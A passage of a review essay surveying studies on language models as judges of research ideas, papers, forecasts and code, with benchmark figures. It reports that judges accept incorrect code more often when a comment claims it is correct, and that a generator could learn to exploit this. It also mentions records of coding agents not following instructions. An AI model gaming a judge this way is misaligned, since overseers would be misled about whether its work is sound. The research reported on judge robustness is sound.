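Novelty is hard to judge because it requires knowing what already exists and what a specialist would think of next. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) simplifies the task by using research questions, which a judge can assess without assessing a method. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions reconstructed from 746 well-cited computer-science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote out the question each paper had pursued, and human checkers approved all 50 questions in a sample.

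Six models then read the earlier work behind each paper, and each wrote five questions of its own. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the questions for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap in the literature. For each criterion, a model's best question out of five was compared with the one from the paper. This gives the models an advantage, because they have five attempts at a high score.

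OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best. The table shows its results on non-obviousness, based on the two judges' combined verdicts. GPT-5.5 won if both judges scored its question higher, and tied if at least one judge scored the questions equally and neither scored GPT-5.5's lower.

| How the judges saw the questions | GPT-5.5 wins | Ties | GPT-5.5 loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 27% | 59% | 14% |
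| Side by side | 49% | 37% | 14% |

When judges saw the questions together, many ties became wins for GPT-5.5, while its losses hardly changed. In the study by Bao and colleagues, direct comparison brought judges closer to the scientists' opinions. Here it mainly strengthened a preference for the model's questions, so having fewer ties doesn't necessarily make the verdicts more valid.

Two experts compared 50 pairs of questions, each with one from a paper and one from GPT-5.5, without knowing which came from the paper. On non-obviousness, one expert preferred the paper's question in 78% of pairs and the other in 56%. Gemini preferred GPT-5.5's question in 82% of the same pairs. DeepSeek preferred GPT-5.5's question in 52% and the paper's in 18%, and the rest were ties.

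Sinhahajari and colleagues report that the experts agreed with each other on 60% of the pairs, while an expert and a judge agreed on between 22% and 40%. Chance explains much of the difference. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.21 for the two experts and between 0.03 and 0.06 for each expert with each judge, when calculated from the published totals. The judges' general preference was the opposite of the experts', but their verdicts on individual pairs were almost no help in predicting an expert's choice. If the judges had simply reversed the experts' choices, kappa would have been clearly negative. All of these values are rough because they come from two experts and 50 pairs.

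The experts complained that many generated questions had the form of a research gap but were narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. Gemini could detect this when the researchers asked it directly to rate dependence on a single source from 0 to 3, with lower scores for broader questions. The papers' questions averaged 0.47, while the models' averages ranged from 1.00 to 1.55. Gemini's novelty scores had largely failed to reflect this fault, so a more specific rubric might help. A simple measure of text similarity would not, because the papers' questions were closer to the background text than the generated ones were.

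These results seem to conflict with TASTE, where the models' novelty ratings correlated moderately with the researchers' labels. One possible explanation is a general preference for machine-generated ideas. Such a preference could favour one side in RQ-Bench, where one side came from a model and the other from a published paper, but not in TASTE, where a language model wrote every proposal.

### Finished papers

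A finished paper gives a judge more information than a short proposal, and the best-known result for papers is more favourable. Lu and colleagues compared their Automated Reviewer with ICLR decisions. The reviewer generates five reviews, then makes a final decision in the role of a senior committee member. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of ICLR-accepted papers it accepts and the share of ICLR-rejected papers it rejects. A reviewer that rejects every paper scores 0.50, however selective the conference.

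| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy | Accepts a rejected paper | Rejects an accepted paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 0.69 | 0.65 | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 0.66 | 0.63 | 52% | 17% |

The model could have seen decisions on the older papers during training, but not on the 2025 papers. Its balanced accuracy fell only from 0.69 on the older papers to 0.66 on the 2025 ones, level with human reviewers. However, the human figures come from the NeurIPS consistency experiment, which covered different papers at a different conference.

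The Automated Reviewer and human reviewers also make opposite kinds of error, despite their equal scores. Suppose a conference receives 100 papers and would accept 32 of them, the acceptance rate at ICLR 2025. At the 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer would pass 27 of those 32 and 35 of the other 68. Human reviewers would pass 15 of the 32 and 12 of the 68. More than half of the papers passed by the Automated Reviewer would be ones the conference would reject, compared with a little under half for the humans. The Automated Reviewer loses few good papers, so its errors are acceptable in a first filter that people will check, but they are much more serious in a loop that keeps and builds on everything that passes.

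Lu and colleagues also report a higher F1 score for their reviewer, 0.67 on the 2025 papers against 0.49 for humans. F1 combines the share of accepted papers that a reviewer finds with the share of its acceptances that are correct. It tends to rise when a sample contains more accepted papers, and 44% of the 2025 sample had been accepted. Accepting every paper in that sample would have given an F1 of 0.61, so the F1 comparison is much weaker evidence for their reviewer than the balanced accuracy is.

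Leniency also varies considerably between models. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Most gave higher scores than the human reviewers. Llama-3.3-70B's scores were between 1.5 and 2.4 points too high on a ten-point scale, depending on the conference, while GPT-5.4's were about half a point too low at both ICLR conferences. A test of one automated reviewer is therefore a poor guide to another that uses a different model, and replacing the model can change how many papers pass.

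### A useful review with an unreliable score

A reviewer's comments can help an author find a mistake or a missing experiment even when the overall verdict is wrong. Some of the best results for language models concern comments rather than scores. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study of about 5,000 papers in which GPT-4's feedback overlapped with human feedback by 30–39%, similar to the overlap between two humans. They also cite a trial at ICLR in which 27% of reviewers revised their assessments after receiving optional feedback from a language model.

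In their own comparison, Li and colleagues found that models and people focus on different weaknesses. Nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticism to clarity than human reviewers did. The largest gap was 20 percentage points, for GPT-5-mini. Several models focused more on reproducibility. These differences can help an author, because a second reviewer who repeats the first adds little. The models' scores may still be sensitive to writing, since a judge can reward fluent prose without commenting on it.

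The AAAI conference tried automated reviews on a large scale for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that authors, reviewers and senior committee members generally found the reviews useful and preferred them to human reviews for technical accuracy and research suggestions. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, provided credits for the system. The survey measured what participants thought of the reviews, not whether a score would have picked the right papers.

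Participants also found that the system misread some equations and tables, wrote more than they wanted to read, and had difficulty deciding which problems were important. An author who knows the work can skip a trivial objection and act on a serious one, but a judge that has to produce a single score must make that distinction itself.

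## Do judge scores predict how an idea turns out once it is tested?

A judge and an expert can agree about a proposal and both be wrong, for example because they both like ambitious ideas that usually fail. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) note in *TasteVal* that TASTE checks models against researchers' preferences rather than results. A more demanding test is to carry out the idea and compare the result with the judge's earlier score.

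### Model-written ideas, before and after the experiments

Two linked studies from Stanford University examined this question for human reviewers. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural-language processing (NLP). Some wrote research ideas, and others reviewed those ideas mixed with ideas from a language-model agent, without knowing the source. The reviewers rated the agent's ideas as more novel than the experts' (p < 0.05) and slightly less feasible.

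At that stage nobody had tried the ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry them out. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a randomly chosen, anonymous idea on one of those topics. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from the agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset but not the method. A panel of 58 experts then reviewed the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

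The table gives average scores out of ten, first for the idea alone and then for the finished project.

| | Human ideas | Model ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

Scores fell significantly more for the model ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas finished ahead, but their lead is not statistically significant when each project counts once. It is significant on most measures when all 181 reviews count separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent evidence. The study shows that the model ideas lost their advantage, but it doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

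For individual ideas, the early scores also correlated only weakly with the later ones in most cases, and for the model ideas the correlation on excitement was moderately negative. Noise accounts for some of this. If each idea had four reviews per round, and reviewers agreed as little as they do at ICLR or in ACL Rolling Review, an idea's average scores in the two rounds would correlate at only about 0.4 to 0.6 even if both rounds measured the same thing.

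The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed the method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards they could see, for example, that an elaborate prompting method hardly improved on a simple one. They also noticed missing comparisons with established methods, unsuitable measurements and high computing costs, which they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals.

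One model idea excited reviewers because it included a plan for native speakers of several languages to rate the outputs. The researcher who carried it out used a language-model judge instead, and a reviewer then complained that it was hard to tell whether the outputs had improved. Six model ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way. When Si and colleagues excluded those six, scores still dropped significantly more for model ideas than for human ideas.

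All the ideas concerned prompting techniques, and the model dates from 2024, so the size of the drop may differ for other research or newer models. Researchers spent less time on the model ideas (94 hours against 113), but reviewers rated the two groups almost equally on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, so weaker execution probably doesn't explain much of the difference.

A judge that reproduced these experts' early ratings perfectly would have shared their optimism about the model ideas.

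### Forecasting which of two methods will win

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) checks models' predictions against measured results. Each question describes a research goal and two methods, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training. The model has to predict which method did better on most of the benchmarks (standard tests). The team took the methods and results from conference papers and kept the results out of the descriptions. It used 6,000 pairs of methods for training and 1,585 for testing. At least one method in every test pair appeared after the base model's training data ended.

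That base model, GPT-4.1, scored 77% after training on the 6,000 pairs and 52% without that training, using a tool that searched earlier papers in both cases. Other leading models of the time also scored about 52%.

Wen and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and counted an answer as wrong if it changed with the order. Under this rule, a model that guessed afresh each time would score 25%. A model that answered consistently on three-quarters of the pairs, and was right on 69% of those, would score 52%. The untrained models, whose results the paper describes as no better than random guessing, may therefore have had some ability to pick the right answer, and part of the gain from training may be greater consistency.

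Five researchers with relevant backgrounds answered each of 45 NLP questions. Their majority vote was right on 22 (48.9%), while the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best-performing researcher on each topic, chosen with the answers known, raised the human score to 27. The seven-question gap between the system and the majority vote is too small to be sure how far the system outperforms experts. But the experts' near-chance score fits the Stanford result, since it suggests that people in a field find it hard to tell from a description which method will work.

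Authors usually report that their own method beats older ones, so a trained model could do well by picking whichever method looks newer, without judging the methods at all. But Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older method had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing descriptions also made little difference, though the system slightly favored longer descriptions.

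They also asked a language model to suggest features that distinguished the system's preferred methods, such as greater complexity, and tested 289 of these features. On average, the system was right on 81% of pairs when the feature favoured the winner and on 69% when it favoured the loser. The system seems to rely somewhat on such features, but it still does much better than chance when they favour the loser. Most of these checks sort existing descriptions into groups, so they can't show how the system would respond to a generator that had learned to write descriptions it prefers.

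The last test used 33 unpublished comparisons from ideas in the Stanford project, each between a new method and its baseline. The system was right on 21 (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) also reached 77% in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, using a much smaller open model trained on results from public leaderboards. GPT-5 scored 61% without that training. The methods in their main test set come from the same years as those in the training set, so the model may already have been trained on text about some of them. Wen and colleagues separated their data by date, which tests forecasting better.

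### Forecasts from 2026 models

Newer models can forecast some results without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how one change to a small machine-learning program would affect its score. Language models had proposed the changes for eight past competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. Each forecasting model received the task, the current code and score, the proposed idea and the exact edit. The team compared the predictions with the measured scores for 269 ideas.

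| Model | R² | Right direction | Expected share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

R² is the share of the variation in the predictions that the real outcomes explain. The last column is the square root of R². It estimates what a loop would gain by running only the model's top-ranked idea, as a fraction of the gain from always finding the best one, assuming that predictions and outcomes follow a bell-shaped distribution.

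Every model underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations (measured against all the changes on that task), Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2 and Kimi K3 about 0.5. A loop could use such forecasts to discard likely failures, but they would be less helpful for recognising an unusually large success. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier work in which models instead overestimated the effects found in social-science experiments.

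Two features of the test probably made forecasting easier. The team asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, which spread the outcomes more widely than in a loop where every idea is supposed to help. The competitions are also public, so the models may have read about what worked in them. However, each experiment ran only once, and the resulting noise would make even a perfect forecaster look worse. Accuracy also varied by task. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

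The models did not measurably favor their own ideas. Their forecasts for their own ideas were 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic than other models' forecasts for the same ideas (95% interval: −0.06 to 0.08).

Jaffe and Sherburn tested forecasts on more substantial work, using 1,173 experiments from four machine-learning research tasks. The models could see each project's earlier experiments and scores. Jaffe and Sherburn measured errors relative to the usual change in score between consecutive experiments. Predicting the best score so far gave an average error of 0.56, and predicting the latest score gave 0.61. Because training runs vary randomly, even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. The best models' error was about halfway between 0.61 and 0.21, so they clearly beat the simple guesses but could not replace the experiments.

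*MLE-World* (2026) describes a model trained on past results to predict what happens when a machine-learning program runs. It was more accurate than two much larger models that were given only a prompt, and its predictions took far less computing time.

### Citations as the outcome

Most research has no single benchmark score, and some groups use citations instead. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had clearly more citations. They trained a judge to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Their best judge was right on 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, which is practically the same on a test of 1,000 pairs.

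The trained judge did equally well on papers from 2025, after its training period. The gains also remained when Tong and colleagues matched papers by author and institution, or by topic, so the gains did not come only from favouring famous names and fashionable subjects.

An author may cite a paper to build on its result, use its dataset or disagree with it. Citations therefore measure how much attention and use a paper gets, not whether its claims are correct. The same judge, trained only on citations, also picked the paper with more online attention in 86.3% of pairs and the one with better ICLR review scores in 88.5%. Tong and colleagues see this as evidence of general scientific judgement. It could equally reflect an ability to recognise papers that people will like, since all three measures depend on readers' reactions.

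Judging a paper is also different from judging an idea. A judge that predicts citations from an abstract can usually see the results of the experiments, which don't exist yet for an untested proposal.

Tong and colleagues nevertheless used a smaller version of the judge to train a generator of new ideas. Three language models preferred the trained generator's ideas to those of the original generator in 81.5% of cases. But the figure was 73.0% when the generator was trained with an ordinary model, without citation training, as the judge. Most of the improvement could therefore come from learning what language-model judges prefer in general. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas, so the study doesn't show whether they would have led to better research.

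Publication records are another possible source of labels. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) proposes training judges on where a field has published its research and how prestigious those outlets are. In its tests, leading models without this training performed close to chance and judged too generously. A judge trained on these records would learn to predict the decisions of editors and reviewers, who, like other experts, can be wrong.

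### Whole research projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two complete projects, using the main questions from two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tabular data expects. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use and access to specialised processors. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper on each question.

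The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors still gave the papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results. The authors knew that an agent had written the papers and had their own preferred approach to the question, which may have made them harsher, but they raised serious objections, including that the data were poorly chosen and the conclusions went far beyond the evidence.

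The main problem was what the agents did with their ideas, not the ideas themselves. The researchers thought the agents' hypotheses resembled their own early ones, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets, abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours and wrote up weak negative results. A judge that saw only the starting hypotheses could not have predicted this.

The agents also had language models review their drafts. Their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that favourable verdict too much weight. The final automated reviews listed many of the same problems the experts raised, but mixed them with minor complaints. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell how accurate the reviewers were, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right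 both times.

The less an idea's description leaves open, the better a judge can predict the result. Bansal and colleagues had two models independently implement the same 66 ideas, and for 58 of them the changes in score were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. The description largely determined the experiment, so a judge had enough information for a useful forecast. In the projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied, similar starting hypotheses led to a conference submission when humans pursued them and a rejected paper when an agent did. The evidence supports using judges to forecast how a precisely described method or code change will perform on a fixed measurement, or which finished paper will attract more citations. It doesn't yet support using a judge's score for a proposal to predict whether an open-ended project will succeed.

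## Can a judge grade research code, or only its description?

Code settles many of the details that a written proposal leaves open, and a computer can run it. Grading research code can involve three different questions:

- Does the code run and pass its tests?
- Does it do what the write-up claims?
- Is it good research engineering, which other people can read, check and build on?

A program can determine whether code runs and passes a given set of tests, and it can check some of the claims in a write-up. In *ReplicationBench* (2025), agents try to reproduce numerical results from astrophysics papers. The papers' authors set a tolerance for each number, and a program marks answers within it as correct. A correct number doesn't prove that the agent followed the paper's method, so experts also read records of the agents' work to look for guesses and workarounds. A program can also check code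 formatting or measure how much of the code the tests cover, but it can't decide whether a design is needlessly complicated.

### Picking the program that works

Testing code requires someone to write the tests and pay for the computer time, so some systems have a judge read the code instead. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works with 26 judges and 5,352 pairs. In the main task, each pair consisted of two solutions to a programming-competition problem, one that passed every test and one that failed at least one. The judge read the problem and both solutions, in each order, and had to pick the correct one without running any code.

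Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, averaging 82% across this task and two similar ones that covered code repair and test writing. Guessing would give 50%, and every model that did not reason at length before answering scored below 60%. Some judges' accuracy changed by up to 14 percentage points depending on whether the correct solution came first or second. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may well do better.

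Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct solution in only 62% of the pairs labelled hard, and many judges scored below 50%. But Jiang and colleagues defined difficulty by how many strong judges got a pair wrong, which guarantees low scores on the hard pairs.

An automated research loop usually chooses among more than two candidates. In a further test, the judge succeeded only if it preferred a correct solution to every incorrect one in a set of five. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 82% of the time on solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 42% of the time on its own. All 17 judges in this test did worse on Gemini's solutions, so the most likely explanation is that a stronger generator makes mistakes that are harder to spot. If so, judges will have to improve as generators do to remain as accurate as they are now.

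As in the study by Bao and colleagues, scoring items one at a time produced many ties, in this case about half of the pairs. One judge, QwQ-32B, scored the correct solution higher in 46% of pairs, lower in 7%, and the same in the rest. Breaking the ties at random would raise its accuracy to about 69%, compared with 77% when it saw both solutions together.

The prompt also affects how readily a judge accepts code. According to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), models that compared code with its requirements, without running tests, often rejected correct programs. More elaborate prompts made this worse. When GPT-4o had to explain its verdicts, it accepted none of the faulty programs on two standard benchmarks, but it also rejected more of the correct ones.

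### Comments, names and unused functions

The computer ignores a program's comments, which are notes for human readers, and most variables can be renamed without changing what the program does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such features change a judge's verdict. They collected 200 problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution to each, and removed all the comments. They then changed the solutions in six ways that did not affect their behaviour. The table shows GPT-4o's results for Python.

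| Change to the program | Correct programs it accepted | Incorrect programs it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% |
| A comment stating that the code is correct | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| A comment implying an expert author | 84.6% | 60.8% |
| A comment implying a beginner | 79.6% | 71.0% |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 60.5% | 82.5% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3% | 55.4% |
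| One function that the program never uses | 77.7% | 67.2% |

The average of the two columns stays between 71% and 75% in every row. The changes mostly affected how often GPT-4o called a program correct, and had much less effect on how well it told correct programs from incorrect ones. If every candidate carried the same comment, the ranking might hardly change. But a generator that learned to add the comment would gain an advantage over one that didn't, because GPT-4o accepted 37% of the incorrect programs without the comment and 49% with it.

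The same comment had an even larger effect on Llama 3.1 70B, raising the share of correct Python programs it accepted from 49% to 83%. The share of incorrect programs it rejected fell by 25 percentage points. Larger models were not consistently more robust. For example, comments describing the wrong task affected GPT-4o more than the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

Moon and colleagues found no consistent effect from adding one unused function, but adding more made Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient. With eight, it accepted 89% of correct Python programs instead of 80%, and rejected 47% of incorrect ones instead of 64%. Random variable names also tended to make judges more lenient, although people would probably find such code harder to read.

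Moon and colleagues then had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before giving its verdict. The average effect of the six changes on incorrect programs fell from 8.4 points to 4.1. However, the model's accuracy on unchanged programs also fell, from 72% to 67%, and the comment claiming correctness still raised its acceptance of correct programs by 8 points.

Removing all comments before judging would prevent some of these effects, but comments can also contain useful information. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the judges' average accuracy was 70.3% with comments and 69.3% without them. It was 71.4% when judges also saw the generator's explanation around its code, though Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge, did slightly worse with the explanation. The models wrote these explanations while trying to solve the problem, not to influence a judge, so the explanations were probably more helpful than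 the text a loop would produce after selecting for high scores.

### Does the code match the paper?

A program can pass all its tests and still use a different method from the one in the paper. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real examples of such discrepancies from reproduction studies and from problems that users had reported on GitHub. In one, the code squeezes two sets of values into the range from 0 to 1, a step missing from the paper. Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 models each paper with its code and asked for a list of discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the known ones.

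The true rate for all discrepancies may be lower, because the benchmark includes only cases that GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could both confirm from a description, or that a person confirmed when the two models disagreed. It therefore leaves out some discrepancies that are hard to recognise even after someone points them out.

The discrepancies that models report between a paper and its code are usually real. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the reports on 20 papers by hand and added the confirmed discrepancies to those already known, for a total of 129. GPT-5 found 51% of these, and 88% of its reports were correct. A reported discrepancy is worth investigating, but a report of none is weak evidence that the code matches the paper.

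Models had the most difficulty with components that are in the code but not in the paper. These omissions matter because an undocumented trick may be responsible for a method's success. *Dude* (2026) explains that a judge that starts from the paper's claims and looks for each one in the code will miss anything the paper never mentions, while a judge that starts from the code will find it but also report many trivial details that no paper would include. The paper's system, also called Dude, searches in both directions and filters out the trivial details, which improved both the share of discrepancies it found and the accuracy of its reports.

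### Grading a replication

Replications are a useful test for judges because judges can compare the work with the original paper. *PaperBench* (2025) tests whether agents can reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch. A detailed rubric for each paper breaks the work into many yes-or-no items, and a judge marks each one. To check the judges, researchers graded partial replications of five papers by hand. OpenAI's o3-mini was the most cost-effective judge, with an F1 score of 0.83 and a cost of $66 per paper.

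Running the replications is expensive, so the benchmark also has a cheaper version, which *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) describes as grading the code without running it or checking the results. A high score on this version means that the judge rated the code as implementing the method, but the code may still not work.

More recent judges also use detailed rubrics. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) compared two GPT-5.5 judges, one with a separate rubric for each task and one with the same general instructions for every task. The judge with task-specific rubrics agreed better with human rankings and was more consistent than either the other judge or the human raters, but it still disagreed with people on several tasks. The paper recommends it as a source of training rewards partly because less of the variation in its scores is noise, which makes the scores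 more reliable but doesn't show that they are valid.

*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, found a similar difference between consistency and agreement with experts. Judges running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 graded the same papers four times. They gave the same rating every time on 90% and 95%, respectively, of the rubric items specific to each research problem. Agreement between the rubrics and scientists was much lower on scientific quality and impact, at about 69%, with a wide margin of error. Rubrics work best for specific questions, such as whether an agent ran a particular comparison, and less well for deciding whether the work was worth doing.

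### When code passes its tests but maintainers reject it

Tests miss problems too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with human reviews of agents' code. For its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agent could not see the projects' own tests, and its code passed them in 38% of attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 submissions and found none that could be merged into the project without changes.

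Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the project's tests had missed. METR estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes to fix. The original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks, so the agent's code was still useful. These estimates are rough, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

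The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used four real maintainers from three projects. They reviewed 296 code changes written by five models for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that grades solutions with tests, and 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human changes.

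METR used that 68% to adjust for how strict and inconsistent the maintainers were. The models' average success rate was 35 points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests before the adjustment, and 24 points lower after it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge about half of the changes that pass the tests. The 68% comes from only 47 changes, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

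Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for not following the project's conventions. They rejected others because the code failed to solve the problem or broke something else, which better tests could catch. METR doesn't treat the gap as a fundamental limit on the models, since the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers can usually revise their work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

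Research code doesn't always need to meet a maintainer's standard, because a script for a single experiment can be untidy and still give a correct result. Poor code is a bigger problem in a loop that builds each new version on the last. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists OpenAI and Google among the companies that now publish scores on FrontierCode, which combines correctness with other signs that code is ready to merge.

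### The same code with two descriptions

Suppose a loop receives two submissions, A and B, with the same code but different descriptions. The code adds random noise to the images used to train a classifier, and accuracy on the test images rises from 80% to 82%.

> A: Adding noise to the training images raised accuracy from 80% to 82%.  
> B: Adding noise to the training images raised accuracy from 80% to 82%. The noise forces the model to learn shapes instead of textures, so the gain will carry over to new kinds of image.

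B makes a larger claim but offers no extra evidence for it. The claim could be true, but if B's code works on new kinds of image, so does A's. B therefore doesn't deserve a higher score for how well its method generalises. Whether a judge can recognise this depends on what it reads:

| What the judge reads | What differs | What the judge can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | B's extra claim | Neither that the code is the same nor whether the claim is true |
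| Code only, side by side | Nothing | That the submissions are identical |
| Code and descriptions | B's extra claim | That the code is identical, if it compares the files |
| Run logs only | At most, random variation between runs | Which experiments took place, and whether any used new kinds of image |

If a judge is given only two identical pieces of code, any preference must come from their order or from noise. If it scores them one at a time, the scores should be about the same, but it can't detect that the pieces are identical. A simple program that compares files can detect this without a judge. If one version has a confident explanation in a code comment, however, the program has to remove the comments before comparing the files.

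A judge given the descriptions as well as the code may still be influenced by B's extra claim. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Bias in the Loop*. They kept each pair of programs fixed and changed one cue at a time in the judge's prompt, such as an appeal to authority or a suggestion that one version was more refined. Several cues moved the judges towards the program the cue favoured. Accuracy rose when that program was correct and fell substantially when it wasn't. Each pair had one right answer, so they didn't measure how often a judge would prefer one of two identical programs.

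Run logs provide different evidence. If both submissions use the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) on the same computer setup, their results should normally match. With different seeds, A might reach 82.1% and B 81.8%, and a judge could mistake this chance variation for a real difference. The logs can also show that nobody tested either submission on new kinds of image, which leaves B's claim unsupported.

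A judge may not notice when a long log contradicts the description of the work. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 200 records of coding agents at work. The judges agreed well with people on specific checks, such as whether an agent had exhausted its computing resources. They had more trouble judging whether the agent had followed its instructions, because this meant tracking every action from start to finish. It is therefore better to ask a judge "Did any run use a different set of images?" than "Does the log support the description?"

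Outside reviewers often don't have access to the logs. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result. Without logs, a reviewer who has A and B can still confirm that the code is identical, but somebody has to run that code on new kinds of image to find out whether B's claim is true.

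## How is a judge's score calibrated, and what can calibration not repair?

A research group can't run every experiment or ask experts about every idea, but it can usually afford to check a sample. An anchor set is a sample of items with trusted human or experimental labels. Calibration uses those labels to correct a judge's scores, or the probabilities it states, so that they match the levels and frequencies found in the labels. A judge can be right or wrong in three different respects:

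- **Level:** does an idea that gets a 7 deserve a 7?
- **Discrimination:** do better ideas get higher scores?
- **Stated confidence:** when the judge gives each of a group of ideas a 70% chance of being good, are 70% of them good?

A judge that scores every idea two points higher than the experts do still ranks the ideas exactly as they do. If it instead gave every idea the experts' average score, it would be right on average, but its scores wouldn't distinguish better ideas from worse ones.

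### Wrong levels, useful rankings

Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, and his co-authors give language models the official instructions for assessors in the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research. They ask the models to grade published journal articles on the REF scale, which runs from 1* (nationally recognised) to 4* (world leading).

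*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026), which Thelwall co-wrote, tested three models on 58 articles that a department at Sheffield had already rated in private. Each model scored each article 30 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash, reading the articles as PDFs, gave a score of 3 in 95.2% of its 1,740 attempts. When the ChatGPT models read the full text, no article's average fell below 2.89, although the department's ratings covered all four levels. Yet the averages correlated positively with the department's ratings for every model and format, and the correlation was statistically significant in all but one marginal case.

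An invented example in *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) explains how this can happen:

| Article | Human score | Judge's five scores | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.2 |
| B | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 |
| C | 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 2.8 |
| D | 1 | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.6 |

Only B's average matches its human score, but the averages are in the right order. The occasional 2 or 4 shows which way the judge leans, which a single score would usually miss. Thelwall and Mohammadi (2025), in *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, tested averaging on 2,780 articles from medicine and the life sciences. In all 16 comparisons, the average of five scores had a higher rank correlation with the reference scores than a single score did.

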